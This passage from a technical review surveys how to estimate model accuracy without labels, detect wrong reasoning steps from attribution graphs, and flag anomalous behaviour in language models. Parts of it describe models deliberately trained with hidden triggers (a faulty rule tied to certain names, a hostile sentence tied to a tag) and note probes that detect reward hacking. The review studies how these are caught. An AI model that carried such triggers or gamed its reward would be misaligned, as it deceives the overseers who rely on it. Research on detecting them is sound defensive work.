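$R^2$ measures how much of the variation in accuracy across test sets a linear fit on the score explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. Averaged over three networks, $R^2$ on ImageNet was 0.99 for the score and 0.98 for average thresholded confidence. The figures were 0.84 and 0.48 on Office-Home, where the shifts are natural, and 0.61 and 0.59 on the smaller Office-31. The method assumes that the model is well calibrated, so confident errors can make it unreliable.

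A model can also become confidently wrong by assigning most inputs to a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with how evenly the predictions cover the classes. Let $P$ be a table with one row of predicted probabilities for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $k$ classes. Their best score is

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

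where the nuclear norm $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $P$. With four inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the model confidently assigns two inputs to each class. It falls to 0.71 if the model confidently assigns all four to the same class, and to 0.5 if it gives every input even odds.

Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores. These are average values of $R^2$ over several networks for three of them:

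| Test images | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, simulated 3D effects | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than about 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence still worked then, which matters for uses such as diagnosing rare diseases. A high $R^2$ doesn't provide an accuracy figure by itself. To get one, the developer has to fit the line on labelled, shifted data, such as corrupted labelled images, but blur or noise may not resemble the failure of a shortcut.

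The same scores can rank different models on one unlabelled test set, and a developer would want attribution entropy to do the same. On tissue images from a new hospital, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.77 with accuracy across 45 networks, compared with 0.19 for average confidence and 0.11 for average thresholded confidence.

None of these studies compares its scores with attribution drift. The closest comparison is in the graph experiment, where the average entropy of the model's predictions gave no advance warning at any threshold. Attribution drift may therefore appear earlier than a change in output-based scores when the model has a fallback, since those scores estimate the model's current accuracy. Output-based scores have much stronger evidence than attribution drift for detecting a loss of accuracy that has already happened.

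### Monitoring error instead of novelty

Some applications let operators measure error directly without labelling data. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, monitor a network that estimates how the surroundings distort a radio signal. They count a change in radio conditions as drift only if it increases the estimation error, and they detect it from that error instead of from the inputs. Unfamiliar conditions that the network handles well should therefore not trigger an alarm.

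Phones regularly send pilots, symbols that the receiving station knows in advance. Darabi and colleagues hide some of the pilots from the network, let it reconstruct the channel at those points and compare the result with the noisy measurements. If $\hat h_p$ is the reconstruction at pilot $p$, $\tilde h_p$ the measurement and $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated noise variance, the error estimate for $n$ hidden pilots and $M$ antennas is

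$$S = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_p \lVert \hat h_p - \tilde h_p \rVert^2 - \hat\sigma^2 .$$

If the average squared difference is 0.05 and noise accounts for 0.03 of it, the estimated error is 0.02. Every transmission already includes the hidden pilots, which serve as labels, but an ordinary image classifier has no equivalent.

With 100 calibration periods, the detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated settings, and in 128 after the researchers allowed for occasional extreme values. Switching to a conventional estimator whenever that estimator had the lower measured error reduced the average error by 2.4 to 4.1 decibels compared with always using the frozen network.

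But a lower estimation error didn't always mean better reception. In a simulation with repeatedly changing conditions, choosing the estimator with the lower squared error left 33–39% of data blocks undecodable, compared with 16–17% when the conventional estimator ran all the time. Some errors in the channel estimate disturb the receiver more than others of the same size. A statistic that accounts for the error's direction reduced the losses to 19–20%, still slightly worse than the conventional estimator alone.

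## Attribution graphs of correct and incorrect language model answers

Language models have no equivalent of the hidden pilots in a radio signal, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Several researchers therefore look for signs of error in attribution graphs, which show how the words of a prompt and a model's internal features influence one another and the output. They look for errors of every kind, not just those caused by shortcuts, and they train their detectors on answers already marked right or wrong.

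### From a language model to a graph

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. An MLP's individual units are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few features at a time. Like the sparse autoencoders described earlier, a transcoder adds up feature directions $d_j$ multiplied by their strengths $z_j$, but an autoencoder reproduces its own input. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a transcoder for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. Each transcoder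 has 131,072 features and uses the 128 strongest for each token.

The next step is to measure how features influence one another. If the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay at the values they had for a given text, the path from one feature to a later one is linear. The influence of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ is then

$$w_{ij} = z_i\, e_j^{\top} M d_i ,$$

where $e_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ responds and $M$ is the fixed linear map from the place of feature $i$ in the network to that of feature $j$. Holding attention fixed has a cost: the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word.

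Software then traces influence backwards from the most likely next tokens, through the active features, to the words of the prompt. Influence is multiplied along each path and summed across paths. Suppose the output gets 70% of its influence from a feature for multiplication, which gets 90% of its influence from a multiplication sign in the prompt. The sign then accounts for 63% of the influence on the output through this path. A raw graph can have thousands of nodes, so Zhao and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the total influence.

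A few dozen statistics summarise each pruned graph. Some count the remaining features in each layer or describe how strong and influential they are. Others describe the graph's shape: its density, the number of separate pieces, how much influence passes through a few hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The list also includes the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the model's output probabilities, both of which a developer can get without a graph.

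### Detecting wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues had Llama write out its steps, known as a chain of thought, as it solved arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and mathematical word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger language model judged whether each step was correct. For the arithmetic and Boolean problems, a program also checked that the remaining expression still had the right value, and they kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a chain, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

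They then trained a classifier that combines decision trees to predict from the graph statistics whether a step was wrong. The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | AUROC, graph statistics | AUROC, best baseline | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79.2% |
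| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 79.6% |

The best baselines use only the model's output scores. Classifiers trained on the model's average activations during a step, with the same correctness labels, reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56, so the labels alone don't explain the advantage of the graph statistics. The Boolean figures are rough because a test set of about 25,000 steps with an error rate of 0.2% contains only about 50 wrong steps.

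An AUROC of 0.925 can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of steps that are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{errors caught}}{\pi \cdot \text{errors caught} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{correct steps flagged}} .$$

If 100 of 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, an error rate of 1%, the classifier flags 95 of them along with about 3,670 correct steps, so only 2.5% of the flagged steps are wrong. At the data's actual error rate of 1.2%, this rises to 3.0%. A reviewer would have to read 38% of all steps to find 95% of the errors. On GSM8K, 7.8% of flagged steps are wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps, and a reviewer would have to read 81% of the steps to find 95% of the errors.

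A stricter threshold catches fewer errors, but each alarm is more likely to be real. Averaged over all recall levels (the share of errors caught), 29% of alarms were real on arithmetic, 14% on GSM8K and 1% on the Boolean task. These percentages may be higher in ordinary use, because requiring both labelling methods to agree probably removed more wrong steps than correct ones.

### Classifiers that don't transfer between tasks

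A developer without labelled errors for a new task might try a classifier trained on another task. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination, and the table gives the AUROC for each.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
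| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best baseline, the energy score, although GSM8K also consists of calculations. The energy score combines all of the model's output scores into one number and needs no labelled errors. Two of the combinations scored below 0.5, so graph patterns that indicate errors in one task can be slightly more common among correct steps in another. Only the transfer from arithmetic to Boolean problems beat the baseline. Training on all three tasks together worked well but requires labels for all three.

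The classifier may partly recognise difficult points in a problem instead of faulty calculations. Zhao and colleagues also computed the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. On GSM8K, these earlier graphs gave an AUROC of 0.703, practically the same as the graphs computed after the step. On arithmetic, they gave 0.860 instead of 0.925, so the later graphs added information there. The classifier also kept its advantage when they compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators.

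The statistics on the graph's shape contributed least. Without them, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell to 0.896 without the feature counts and output probabilities, and to 0.883 without the statistics on the strength and influence of features. These groups evidently carry much of the same information.

When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider range of correct ones, and the unusual graphs belonged to correct steps. A trained classifier can still learn to separate wrong steps from correct ones, but an alarm that looks for unusual graphs would have difficulty detecting the wrong steps because they look typical.

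In two examples, the graph helped find the cause of an error. Given the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero led the model to the correct answer, 147. In the other example, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a mistake involving a minus sign. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, but the two cases were selected, and a person had to interpret the features.

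### Shallow and concentrated graphs

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive retrieved documents along with each question. They ran Llama 3 8B on three datasets whose questions require information from several passages, and had another language model grade the answers. They took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each dataset. They summed the influences between features at each pair of tokens, so each node in their graphs represents a token instead of a single feature.

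They compared six measures. The table illustrates them with two graphs, each with four nodes and three edges: a chain, A → B → C → D, and a star in which A, B and C all point to D. $n$ is the number of nodes in a graph and $m$ is the number of edges. PageRank gives high scores to nodes that receive links from other high-scoring nodes, and the scores sum to one.

| Measure | Definition | Chain | Star | Higher for |
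|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Edges on the longest directed path | 3 | 1 | Correct answers |
| Average degree | $2m/n$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | Correct answers |
| Density | $m/(n(n-1))$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | Correct answers |
| Disconnected triads | Share of node triples with no edges | 0 | 0.25 | Incorrect answers |
| Branching triads | Share of triples in which two nodes point to the third | 0 | 0.75 | Correct answers |
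| Largest PageRank | Highest score of any node | 0.37 | 0.54 | Incorrect answers |

Wrong answers tended to have shallower and more fragmented graphs, with influence concentrated on a few tokens. The pattern was similar in all three datasets and in a second model, Qwen3 8B. Concentrated influence is the warning sign here, whereas Barsbey and colleagues expected shortcut reliance to spread attribution out.

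The six measures overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent measures would. Average degree equals $2(n-1)$ times density, where $n$ is the number of nodes, so the two are equivalent for graphs of the same size. Size can also affect the other measures. A longer answer adds nodes, which can lengthen the longest path and lower the largest PageRank even if the model reasons in the same way. Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison between graphs of equal size. Size probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because density usually falls as a graph grows, yet it was higher for correct answers.

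*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) shows why length matters. Its graphs connect the written steps of a chain of thought and contain nothing from inside the model. On graduate-level science questions, a neural network trained on these graphs predicted whether the final answer was correct with 65% to 71% accuracy, depending on the language model. A simple classifier that used only the length of the chain reached 58% to 66%, and one that used node counts, edge counts, density and degrees did worse than length alone. Steps that merged many lines of reasoning were associated with wrong answers in these graphs, and branching triads were more common in Guo and colleagues' graphs of correct answers. The two kinds of graph represent different things, so a warning sign in one may not be a warning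 sign in the other.

Guo and colleagues also trained a detector on the full graphs, including the six measures. For each dataset, they used 500 labelled graphs for training and validation and 500 for testing. The detector's accuracy was on average 11.5% higher than the language model's when it judged its own answers. The paper shows the absolute accuracies only as bars in a chart. The comparison favours the detector, because it had learned from labelled errors and the language model had not. A classifier trained with the same labels on the model's confidence and the length of its answers would have been a fairer baseline. Half of the test answers were wrong by design, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false for a system that is usually right.

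### A shortcut in retrieved documents

One of Guo and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing for a shortcut. They gave the model 667 questions with a mixture of useful and misleading retrieved passages. When the answer was wrong, the graphs showed less influence among the words of the question and more influence from the question on answer words that matched the passages. They interpret this as a sign that the model was matching the surface of the question without understanding it. The difference was already visible in the first eight of the model's 32 layers.

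They then changed the model's attention to counteract this pattern. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among question words by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. The gain supports their interpretation, but the graph analysis and the test appear to use the same 667 questions, so it may be smaller on new questions.

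This experiment needed the misleading passages because they made surface matching fail. Without such passages, a detector trained on correctness labels can ignore the shortcut or even favour it. Suppose a model answers half of its questions by surface matching and half by combining passages, and both methods are right 90% of the time in the labelled data. Even if the two methods produce very different graphs, the difference doesn't predict errors, so the detector learns to ignore it. If new documents then lower the accuracy of surface matching to 50%, the detector will still rate those answers as highly as before. If surface matching was instead right 95% of the time in the labelled data and combining passages only 85%, the detector learns to rate answers with surface-matching graphs as more likely to be correct.

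### Failures that look like successes

Wrong answers don't always have unusual attributions. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) studied a small diffusion language model with 355 million parameters. Such models start with masked text and fill in words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers adapted integrated gradients to compute attributions to the prompt at any layer and any step.

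The questions gave facts about invented categories, such as "Bob is a yerpus" and "every yerpus is a zumpus", and asked which of two categories Bob belonged to. A chain of two to five facts led to the right answer, and other facts in the prompt were distractions. For each word, they computed $d_i$, its attribution to the correct answer minus its attribution to the incorrect one. They then measured how much of the positive total fell on the correct chain, compared with what chance would give:

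$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{chain}} \max(d_i, 0)}{\sum_{i \in \text{facts}} \max(d_i, 0)} - \frac{\text{words in the chain}}{\text{words in all facts}} .$$

The result was 0.150 for 286 correct answers and 0.138 for 69 incorrect ones. The measure's AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.524, and with so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.45 to 0.60. The measure may be weakly related to correctness, but it is unlikely to be a useful predictor. The average size of $d_i$ didn't separate the groups significantly either.

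Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model found the relevant facts and then used them incorrectly. If so, no statistic of where the attribution falls would reveal the error. However, their formula measures support for the correct answer, even when the model gave a different one. They reverse the sign for failures in another measure, but don't make clear whether they do so here. If the sign stays the same, the result shows that the right facts supported the right answer, but shows little about what led the model to the wrong one. Computing the measure also requires the correct answer and the correct chain of facts, so it can't serve as a label-free warning.

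The same model had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and was strongly biased towards "yes". It was right for 91% of the pairs with the same meaning and 36% of those with different meanings. On average, attribution fell at layer 7.02 for "yes" answers and 7.01 for "no" answers. However, the model was usually confident in "yes" from the start, while it favoured "no" only by a narrow margin when it gave that answer. The comparison was between "yes" and "no" answers, not between right and wrong ones.

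In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined failures on common benchmarks for instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. They used relevance propagation, as in spectral relevance analysis, to explain the difference in score between the wrong token a model chose and a correct alternative. Their graphs can cover prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, which are often too long for graphs built from transcoders.

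Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark were suitable for analysis. The researchers had to find a single token where the answer went wrong, and replacing that token had to correct the answer. This excludes errors that build up over several steps. Among the suitable cases, attributions to the prompt explained most failures in three of the benchmarks. The most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters used a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" had no noticeable influence against that choice, though it did in a larger model. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even with the full graph.

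These explanations depended on human judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether the attributions explained a failure. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of 34 programming cases.

Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the statistics of 23 graphs, all from cases where the attributions to the prompt alone had given no explanation. They grouped the graphs by how relevance built up from layer to layer, and separately by where the relevance came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance. Some patterns recurred, such as large changes in the last few layers, but Tan and colleagues analysed only failures, so the same patterns may be equally common in correct answers. They also measured how concentrated the attributions over the prompt were in 60 failures. The average Gini index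 was 0.73, but we can't tell whether that is high without correct answers for comparison.

### Entropy along a chain of thought

Even without labels, a developer could compute the attribution entropy of each step in a chain of thought and look for unusual values. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this without access to a model's internal features. The method removes one sentence or step at a time and measures how much less probable each later step becomes. A linear regression turns these changes into scores for how much each step depends on the parts of the prompt and the steps before it. The number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of steps.

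Later steps have more text to depend on, so Wei and colleagues divide each step's entropy by its maximum, which is $\log_2 n$ if $n$ parts of the text come before the step. But this doesn't make early and late steps comparable. A step that depends equally on two earlier parts has a normalized entropy of 0.50 if four parts come before it, and 0.17 if 64 do. An alarm for low entropy would go off more readily near the end of a long chain, even if every step depended equally on two earlier parts.

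Other statistics from the same scores vary with the position in the chain. Wei and colleagues applied the method to four reasoning models and five datasets. Early steps depended heavily on the prompt. This dependence then fell, and rose again to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through. They suggest that the models return to the question to check their answer. The peak came later for harder problems, such as logic puzzles. In two of the models, the influence of steps on what followed fell at the end of the chain on GSM8K, but rose on logic puzzles and general knowledge questions. In the other two models, it fell on all three.

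Entropy probably varies in similar ways, because it depends on how attribution is divided between the prompt and the earlier steps. A developer would then have to compare each step with steps at a similar position, from the same model and kind of task. Wei and colleagues leave to future work whether these patterns differ between right and wrong answers.

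## Label-free anomaly detection in language models

The detectors in the previous section were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead uses a set of trusted inputs, on which the developer believes the model works as intended. It records internal quantities while the model processes these inputs, then flags any new input for which the same quantities look unusual, even if the answer looks ordinary. The developer doesn't need examples of the model failing or a theory of how it might fail.

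### Two characters in one model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which used an earlier version of the same data, gives the example of addition, where Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one. A model answering as Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

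Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task. Five of the tasks were arithmetic. The others covered city populations, the hemispheres cities lie in, science questions, text sentiment, and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another).

The trusted set contained only Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test set contained both kinds of name and questions from the hardest quarter, and none of its names appeared in the trusted set. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The original data had only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Adding names made detection harder on many tasks.

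### Activations, attributions and outlier scores

The simplest internal quantities are activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes in each layer. Johnston and colleagues also computed attributions for the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step. A head's attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output $a_h$ were equal to its average $\bar a_h$:

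$$\text{effect}_h \approx (\bar a_h - a_h)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial (s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})}{\partial a_h},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for each answer. Like the attributions in earlier sections, these numbers measure contributions to the output, but they belong to parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt.

An outlier score then measures how far a new input is from the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the trusted inputs:

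$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between quantities. Suppose two heads' attributions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with attributions (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0 from the mean, and one with (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, although their Euclidean distances are equal.

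The local outlier factor compares how tightly packed the trusted inputs are around a new input with how tightly packed they are around its nearest neighbours. It is about 1 for a typical input, and about 3 if the input is three times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. It works better than measuring distance from the average trusted input when the trusted inputs form several clusters, because the average may lie in the empty space between them.

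Both scores work online, which means they judge each new input using only the trusted set. An offline detector also has the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted inputs vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. If a batch contains many Bob-like prompts, they may increase the variation in one direction and so become easier to find. Online detection could catch a problem the first time it occurs, while offline detection suits a developer who reviews many past inputs.

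### No detector worked everywhere

The table gives the AUROC for separating Bob-like from Alice-like prompts, using the local outlier factor combined across layers. An asterisk marks a model that had not properly learned to answer differently for the two characters.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
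| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 0.885* | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |

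Detection was nearly perfect on much of the arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. On language inference, attributions reached an AUROC of 0.957 for Mistral and 0.553 for Llama, but Llama had barely learned the quirk, so there was little to detect. The population task is a fairer comparison because both models had learned the quirk, and there the AUROC was still 0.909 for Mistral and 0.479 for Llama.

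Mistral's language inference result is the best evidence that attributions can add something to activations, which did little better than guessing with the same outlier score. But on sentiment, attributions did worse than guessing for Mistral, and a developer without labelled failures could not have known which of the two tasks attributions would work on. Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, whether they used the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (the two had a correlation of 0.97). The correlation between activations with the Mahalanobis distance and attributions with the local outlier factor was lower, at 0.60, but simply joining activations and attributions did not improve detection.

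Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Quantum entropy came closest, with an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The Llama average includes the three tasks on which Llama hadn't learned the quirk. Excluding them raises the average to 0.90, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, where this detector was perfect. On the population task it reached only 0.538.

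Part of the difficulty came from differences unrelated to Bob. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, so an Alice-like prompt in the test set was unusual too.

### An alarm for the context, not the error

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Bob and Alice agree and those on which they disagree. For Mistral, with attributions and the local outlier factor, it was 0.844 when they agree and 0.840 when they disagree. The detector recognised Bob-like prompts about as well when Bob's answer was the same as Alice's as when it was different.

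Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual way of reaching an answer, so an alarm is weak evidence that the particular answer is wrong. In modular addition, Mistral hardly behaved differently for the two kinds of name, yet its activations separated them almost perfectly. A developer who treated every alarm there as evidence of a faulty rule would have been misled.

### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

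An attribution map divides a model's output among the parts of one input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, from April 2026, relates the output to other examples instead. Methods of this kind usually identify which training examples produced an answer, so they need the training data and the correct labels. This one replaces the training data with a trusted set, whose examples can come from elsewhere, and the correct labels with the model's own answer.

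The idea is that two inputs which depend on the same mechanism should suffer together when that mechanism changes. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, kept close to their trained values. For each altered version, it records how much probability the model still gives to its original answer on every trusted example and on the new input. If a change damages the model's ability to add, for instance, the loss should rise on all its sums. The score for a new input $x$ is the average correlation with the trusted examples $T$:

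$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell_w(z),\, \ell_w(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_w$ is the loss of the version with weights $w$. A low score triggers the alarm. It doesn't show which word of the prompt was responsible, as an attribution map might.

The researchers tested the method on language models trained to write a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. With 313 trusted examples for comparison, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 for Gemma 2 2B at three stages of training, while the best of four activation-based methods scored between 0.834 and 0.972. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992, and the best activation-based method between 0.825 and 0.976. In a harder test, the model wrote the sentence only if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982,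 and the best of the others 0.761.

These results are much better than those from activations, but the planted sentence is easy to recognise without access to the model's internals. The score also depends on the answer's text, so some of the separation may come from the strange reply rather than the mechanism behind it.

The quirky addition task avoids this problem because the answer is always "True" or "False", and the AUROC there was 1.0. However, this was an offline test with only the two original names and questions no harder than those in training. Johnston and colleagues had already obtained an AUROC of 1.0 on their harder version of addition using activations alone. The tasks on which their detectors failed, such as population for Llama, would test the new method better.

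The method is also slow. On one H100 data-centre graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Checking 100,000 inputs with Gemma would take about two weeks instead of about three hours. On images, the method worked almost as well with an eighth of the usual number of weight changes. The researchers suggest running a faster detector on every input and using their method to check the inputs it flags.

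### Measuring a named shortcut with probes

Unlike these two studies, *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) planted shortcuts that hold for most of the training data. It used two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one task, negative film reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third task used a natural shortcut in language inference, where sentence pairs that share many words are more likely to count as matching in meaning.

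Singh trained two probes on the activations in each layer, one to predict the task label and one to predict the shortcut. A linear probe finds a direction in the space of activations, so the two probes give directions $w_c$ and $w_s$. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|w_c^{\top} w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert} .$$

The alignment is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. The reasoning is that a model may contain information about a shortcut without using it, as Achara and colleagues found for gender in image networks, and that alignment with the task direction is a better sign that the model uses it.

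The next table shows results for training data in which 99% of the examples followed the shortcut. The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between test texts with the shortcut and test texts where it was absent or uninformative. Alignment is reported as its approximate range in the deeper layers during training.

| Shortcut | Llama, gap | Llama, alignment | Gemma, gap | Gemma, alignment |
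|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 | 0.25–0.28 | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker label | 30 | 0.09–0.15 | 15 | 0.08–0.15 |
| Shared words | 15 | 0.10–0.15 | 11 | 0.06–0.11 |

Alignment correctly identifies capital letters as the most harmful shortcut for both models. Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% without the shortcut in training to 49.0% with it, no better than guessing. Alignment matches harm less well in the rest of the table. For Llama, the speaker label and shared words had about the same alignment, but the speaker label's gap was twice as large. For capital letters, Gemma had a higher alignment than Llama but a smaller gap. Singh treats the speaker label as a case where the model contains the shortcut without much harm, which fits Gemma better than Llama.

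Singh also changed the training objective to penalize alignment. For capital letters and shared words, this raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points when the shortcut was absent, in all four combinations of model and task. It made almost no difference for the speaker label. Four identical gains would be a surprising coincidence, so the result needs replication.

The measure takes little enough computation to use during ordinary fine-tuning, but it needs labelled examples. Someone must name the shortcut, collect examples in which the shortcut and the task label are unrelated, and label each example for both. Singh used 100 such examples for the reviews and 500 for language inference. A developer with these examples could measure the drop in accuracy directly. For capital letters, a developer can run an even simpler test without labels by changing the case of a review and seeing whether the prediction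 changes.

### Planted quirks and shortcuts learned throughout training

A quirky model has two ways of answering and uses only one of them on the trusted set, but a model that has learned a shortcut throughout training may have just one, which it also uses on the trusted inputs. This is the earlier problem of a shortcut inside the reference set. If a developer drew a trusted set at random from Singh's training data, 99% of its reviews would follow the rule about capital letters, so reviews in capitals would look normal and an ordinary review in mixed case might set off the alarm.

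*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measured how a small amount of contamination in the trusted set affects detection in an image network with a planted marker. The AUROC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.971 when 2% of the trusted images had the same marker, and 0.931 when 5% did. Contamination with a different marker had practically no effect. Detection therefore still works with a few unnoticed cases, but a shortcut learned from most of a model's data would be far more common than 5%.

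The paper's explanation of why its method works also suggests why the method would miss such a shortcut. A planted behaviour that leaves ordinary performance intact has to depend mostly on directions of change in the network's weights that hardly affect that performance. In a small network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on ordinary images, compared with 1,605 on images with the marker. But a shortcut learned throughout training helps to produce the ordinary answers. Changing the weights behind it would raise the loss on both the trusted examples and the new input, so the two losses would be highly correlated and the input would pass as normal.

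The order of learning also differs. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn the correct answers first and Bob's rule later, so the faulty rule was added to a model that already worked. In Barsbey and colleagues' account, the model learns the shortcut first, so the detector may never have a sound model to compare with.

### Monitors in production

Some developers already monitor their models' internals during use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed probes on activations, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). These probes screen for misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and not for faults in the model's own reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score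 without doing the task as intended, is closer to shortcut learning than misuse is. Developers normally train probes on labelled examples, so they use them to detect problems they already know about.

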